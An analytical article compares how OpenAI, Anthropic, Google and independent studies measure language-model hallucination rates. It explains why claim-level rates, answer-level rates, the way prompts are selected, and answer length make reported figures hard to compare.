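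Each SimpleQA answer is a single fact, so the claim-level and answer-level error rates are the same. The error rate depends heavily on how often a model declines to answer. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and the older o4-mini 24%, but their hallucination rates were 26% and 75%, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions and o4-mini almost none. These results give little information about how often either model would make errors in a 500-word answer.

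The 75% agreement between people and OpenAI's grader for typical conversations is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the validation sample. On these four models, the grader marked at most 12.9% of claims as wrong. In a random sample of the same claims, 25% disagreement would mean that people rejected at least 12% of the claims that the grader accepted. Either people found many errors that the grader missed, or the validation sample contained far more flagged claims than usual.

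### How OpenAI's reporting changed

Since then, OpenAI has moved from typical prompts to difficult ones, and from major errors to any errors at the answer level:

| Report | Prompts | Claim level | Answer level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical conversations | Any error | Major errors |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Typical conversations | Any error | Major errors |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Conversations in which users flagged an error | Any error | Any error |
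| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Any error | Any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged | Not one of its two measures | Any error, and repetition of the flagged error |

Both changes at the answer level raise the measured error rate even if the model stays the same. A reader comparing answer-level rates from 2025 and 2026 could easily conclude that models had become less accurate.

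### GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and reports both levels on typical prompts. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, the figures were as follows:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes GPT-5.2's improvement as roughly 30 to 40 percent, but the figure depends on which older model is the baseline. At the answer level, GPT-5.2 is 34% better than GPT-5.1 but only 21% better than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 at both the claim and answer levels. OpenAI more cautiously describes GPT-5.2 as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

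The figures for GPT-5 Thinking are puzzling. In August, 4.5% of its claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers had major errors. Four months later, the share of wrong claims had fallen to a quarter of its August value, while the share of answers with major errors had risen by half. OpenAI uses the latest versions of older models for comparison, so a better version of the model could explain the fall in wrong claims, but more accurate claims shouldn't produce more answers with major errors.

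If OpenAI pools claims across answers, GPT-5.2's answers must average at least seven claims each, because 0.8% of claims are wrong and 5.8% of answers contain a major error. This minimum assumes that every wrong claim is a major error in a different answer. If only one wrong claim in five were major, the average would be at least 36. The December test therefore probably had much longer answers than the August test, an extractor that split them more finely, or a new rule for what counts as major. Whatever the cause, the August and December rates aren't comparable, even for the same model.

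Another set of GPT-5.2 figures circulated without being labeled as claim-level or answer-level. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, repeats Mashable's report that GPT-5.2 Thinking "averages 10.9% hallucinations", compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and that browsing lowers the rate. These are probably shares of answers with a major error when the models have no web access. Browsing would then roughly halve GPT-5.2's rate, from 10.9% to 5.8%, whereas if 10.9% were a claim-level rate, browsing would have to cut it to less than a thirteenth. The 12.7% for GPT-5.1 happens to match o3's published rate from August, but o3's figure is the share of claims that were wrong with browsing on.

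OpenAI also sorted the typical prompts by subject. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five subjects OpenAI chose: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. This is almost certainly the share of claims that are wrong, not the share of answers that contain an error, since 5.8% of answers overall had a major error.

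### User-flagged prompts

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers 18% less likely to contain an error, on prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It gives no absolute rates. If errors are independent and the two models' answers are equally long, these reductions imply an average of about 1.5 errors per GPT-5.2 answer, which is plausible for prompts that had already led to a mistake.

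Choosing prompts this way can make a new model seem more accurate than an old one when it isn't. Suppose two equally accurate models, one old and one new, each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 100 of those questions are the same. If the test consists of the 200 questions the old model got wrong, the old model's original answers have an error rate of 100% and the new model's have 50%. The effect shrinks if the old model answers the questions again, because it will get some of them right the second time. It also shrinks if the flagged errors came from several earlier models. OpenAI says only that they came from conversations with "prior models". A random sample of current conversations doesn't have this problem.

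OpenAI ran the same kind of test on the next default ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that collects published claims with their sources, records OpenAI's figures. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Both are claim-level reductions, and the answer-level reductions were probably smaller.

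### The August 2026 update

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update of that model, has the best design of the later reports. It counts any factual error at both the claim and answer levels, so the two rates cover the same mistakes. It also separates three sets of prompts: fact-heavy questions from real conversations, user-flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI warns that the rates don't represent average use, because it selected prompts on which a model was likely to hallucinate.

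Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered "factual error rates" by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna lowered them by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts and by about 30% on the others. It isn't clear from OpenAI's summary whether these are claim-level or answer-level reductions, and the difference matters on prompts this hard. If GPT-5.5 Instant averaged one independent error per answer, a 60% cut in wrong claims would lower the answer-level rate by 48%. If it averaged two, the same cut would lower it by only 36%.

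Length may again account for part of the improvement. OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of health advice in the same card, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error, but OpenAI doesn't describe a similar adjustment for hallucinations. GPT-5.6 Sol's HealthBench answers averaged 1,514 characters, 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. If answers in the hallucination test shrank by as much, this could explain a fall of up to about a fifth in the answer-level rate, but not a fall of 60%. On the version of HealthBench for clinicians, Sol's answers were slightly longer than its predecessor's.

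### GPT-6 and after

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only the user-flagged conversations. It reports the share of answers with any error and how often the model repeats the particular error a user flagged, but not a claim-level rate. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, with the largest gains at the fastest settings. The two models' answers on HealthBench were almost equally long, so shorter answers are a less likely explanation for these gains.

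Checking whether a new answer repeats an error that a user flagged measures something different from claim-level and answer-level error rates. Suppose a user had flagged an answer that dated Marie Curie's discovery of radium to 1899. A new answer that gives the correct date, 1898, or omits the date passes this test even if it wrongly says she was born in Paris. The grader knows what to look for and makes one decision per answer, so false alarms can't add up over dozens of claims. A developer can use this measure to see whether known mistakes are gone, but not to detect new ones.

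OpenAI kept the test of user-flagged cases in its October 2026 cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the second of which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, advertises "a significant step up on factuality". Because the test is built on past failures, a better result is good evidence of progress on those failures but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations.

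### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has mostly tested factual accuracy with short questions, sorting the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports one test for factual hallucinations and another for input hallucinations, such as describing an attachment the user never sent. Neither test corresponds to OpenAI's claim-level rate for long answers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

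Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, released in December 2024, scores long answers at the answer level. Each of its 1,719 examples gives a model a document and a request. Three judge models from different companies check whether the answer addresses the request, then whether the document supports everything in it. An answer must pass both checks. Gemini 2.0 Flash led at launch with 83.6%, so about 16% of its answers failed. That isn't quite an error rate, because it includes accurate answers that ignored the request.

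In December 2025, Google combined a new version of this test with three others, on short questions, web search and images. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four. Subtracting that score from 100% doesn't give a claim-level or answer-level error rate for long answers, because most of the tests don't involve long answers.

### Independent studies

Independent studies tend to report much higher error rates than OpenAI does. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions with a method called SourceCheckup. A language model splits each response into statements and checks whether the response's cited sources support them. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. For GPT-4o with web search, about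 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one.

These two numbers suggest that unsupported statements cluster strongly in some responses. If they were independent, a 30% rate would leave 83% of five-statement responses with at least one unsupported statement. The observed share, nearly half, is about what independence would predict for responses with only two statements. One likely reason for the clustering is that a dead link or an irrelevant page can leave every statement in a response without support, while a response with one good source may pass entirely. The study tests faithfulness to the cited sources, so many of the unsupported statements may be true. But a citation that doesn't support the advice is still a problem for a patient who wants to check it.

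The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied AI answers about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. That figure includes problems with sourcing, missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not a factual error rate, although it was often reported as one in headlines. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, and 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy.

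Of these figures, the 20% is the most comparable to OpenAI's share of answers with a major error, because journalists also had to judge whether a problem was significant. The study has no claim-level rate. Its main strength is that people who knew the stories in detail read whole answers, so they could notice misleading omissions that a claim-by-claim check would miss. Its main weakness is that different journalists rated the answers for different languages and countries, and they may not have agreed on what was significant.

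The overall figure also doesn't show the large difference between assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing. To find out which assistant got the most facts wrong, a reader would need to look at the accuracy ratings alone.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The models must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge with web search looks for the source and reads its full text where possible. A claim can fail because its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In the February 2026 results, the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Several stronger models have appeared since, so this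 figure is better evidence of the test's difficulty than of current systems' accuracy.

### Which comparisons are valid

Each of these studies defines its error rate differently:

| Study | Unit | What counts as a failure | Evidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Claims and answers | Any factual error (claims), a major one (answers) | Web | Language model |
| SourceCheckup | Statements and responses | No support in the cited sources | Cited pages | Language model |
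| BBC and EBU | Answers | Significant issue of any kind | News reporting | Journalists |
| HalluHard | Claims | Source missing or not supportive | Cited sources and web | Language model |
| FACTS Grounding | Answers | Unsupported content or an inadequate response | Supplied document | Three language models |

Systems in the same row are the safest to compare, because they share the same prompts, evidence and judge. For example, o3 and gpt-5-thinking can be compared in the August 2025 chart, as can the four assistants in the BBC and EBU study. Even then, readers should check that the answers are similar in length before ranking systems by an answer-level rate.

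Comparisons across rows usually fail for several reasons at once. GPT-5.2's error rate of less than 1% on current events is almost certainly a share of claims, while the 20% rate of significant accuracy problems in news is a share of answers. These figures don't conflict, because a claim-level rate of 1% would put an error in 18% of 20-claim answers if errors are independent. But the studies also tested different models on different questions, so the closeness of 18% and 20% doesn't confirm either result.

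SourceCheckup and HalluHard both check citations, and both reported error rates of about 30% for a system with web search, but the similar rates are a coincidence. SourceCheckup tested a 2024 model on common medical questions, while HalluHard tested a much stronger model on deliberately hard questions. The newer system would probably have done far better than the older one on the medical questions.

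Relative improvements don't combine across reports. OpenAI's 33% and 60% reductions can't be multiplied into a 73% reduction, because the prompts changed and the models compared don't form a single sequence. The 33% figure compares GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, with GPT-5.2, while the 60% figure compares the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model for everyday chats. To measure progress over the whole period, someone would have to run the old and new models on one fresh set of prompts, with the same extractor and judge, and publish both rates for any error and for major errors.
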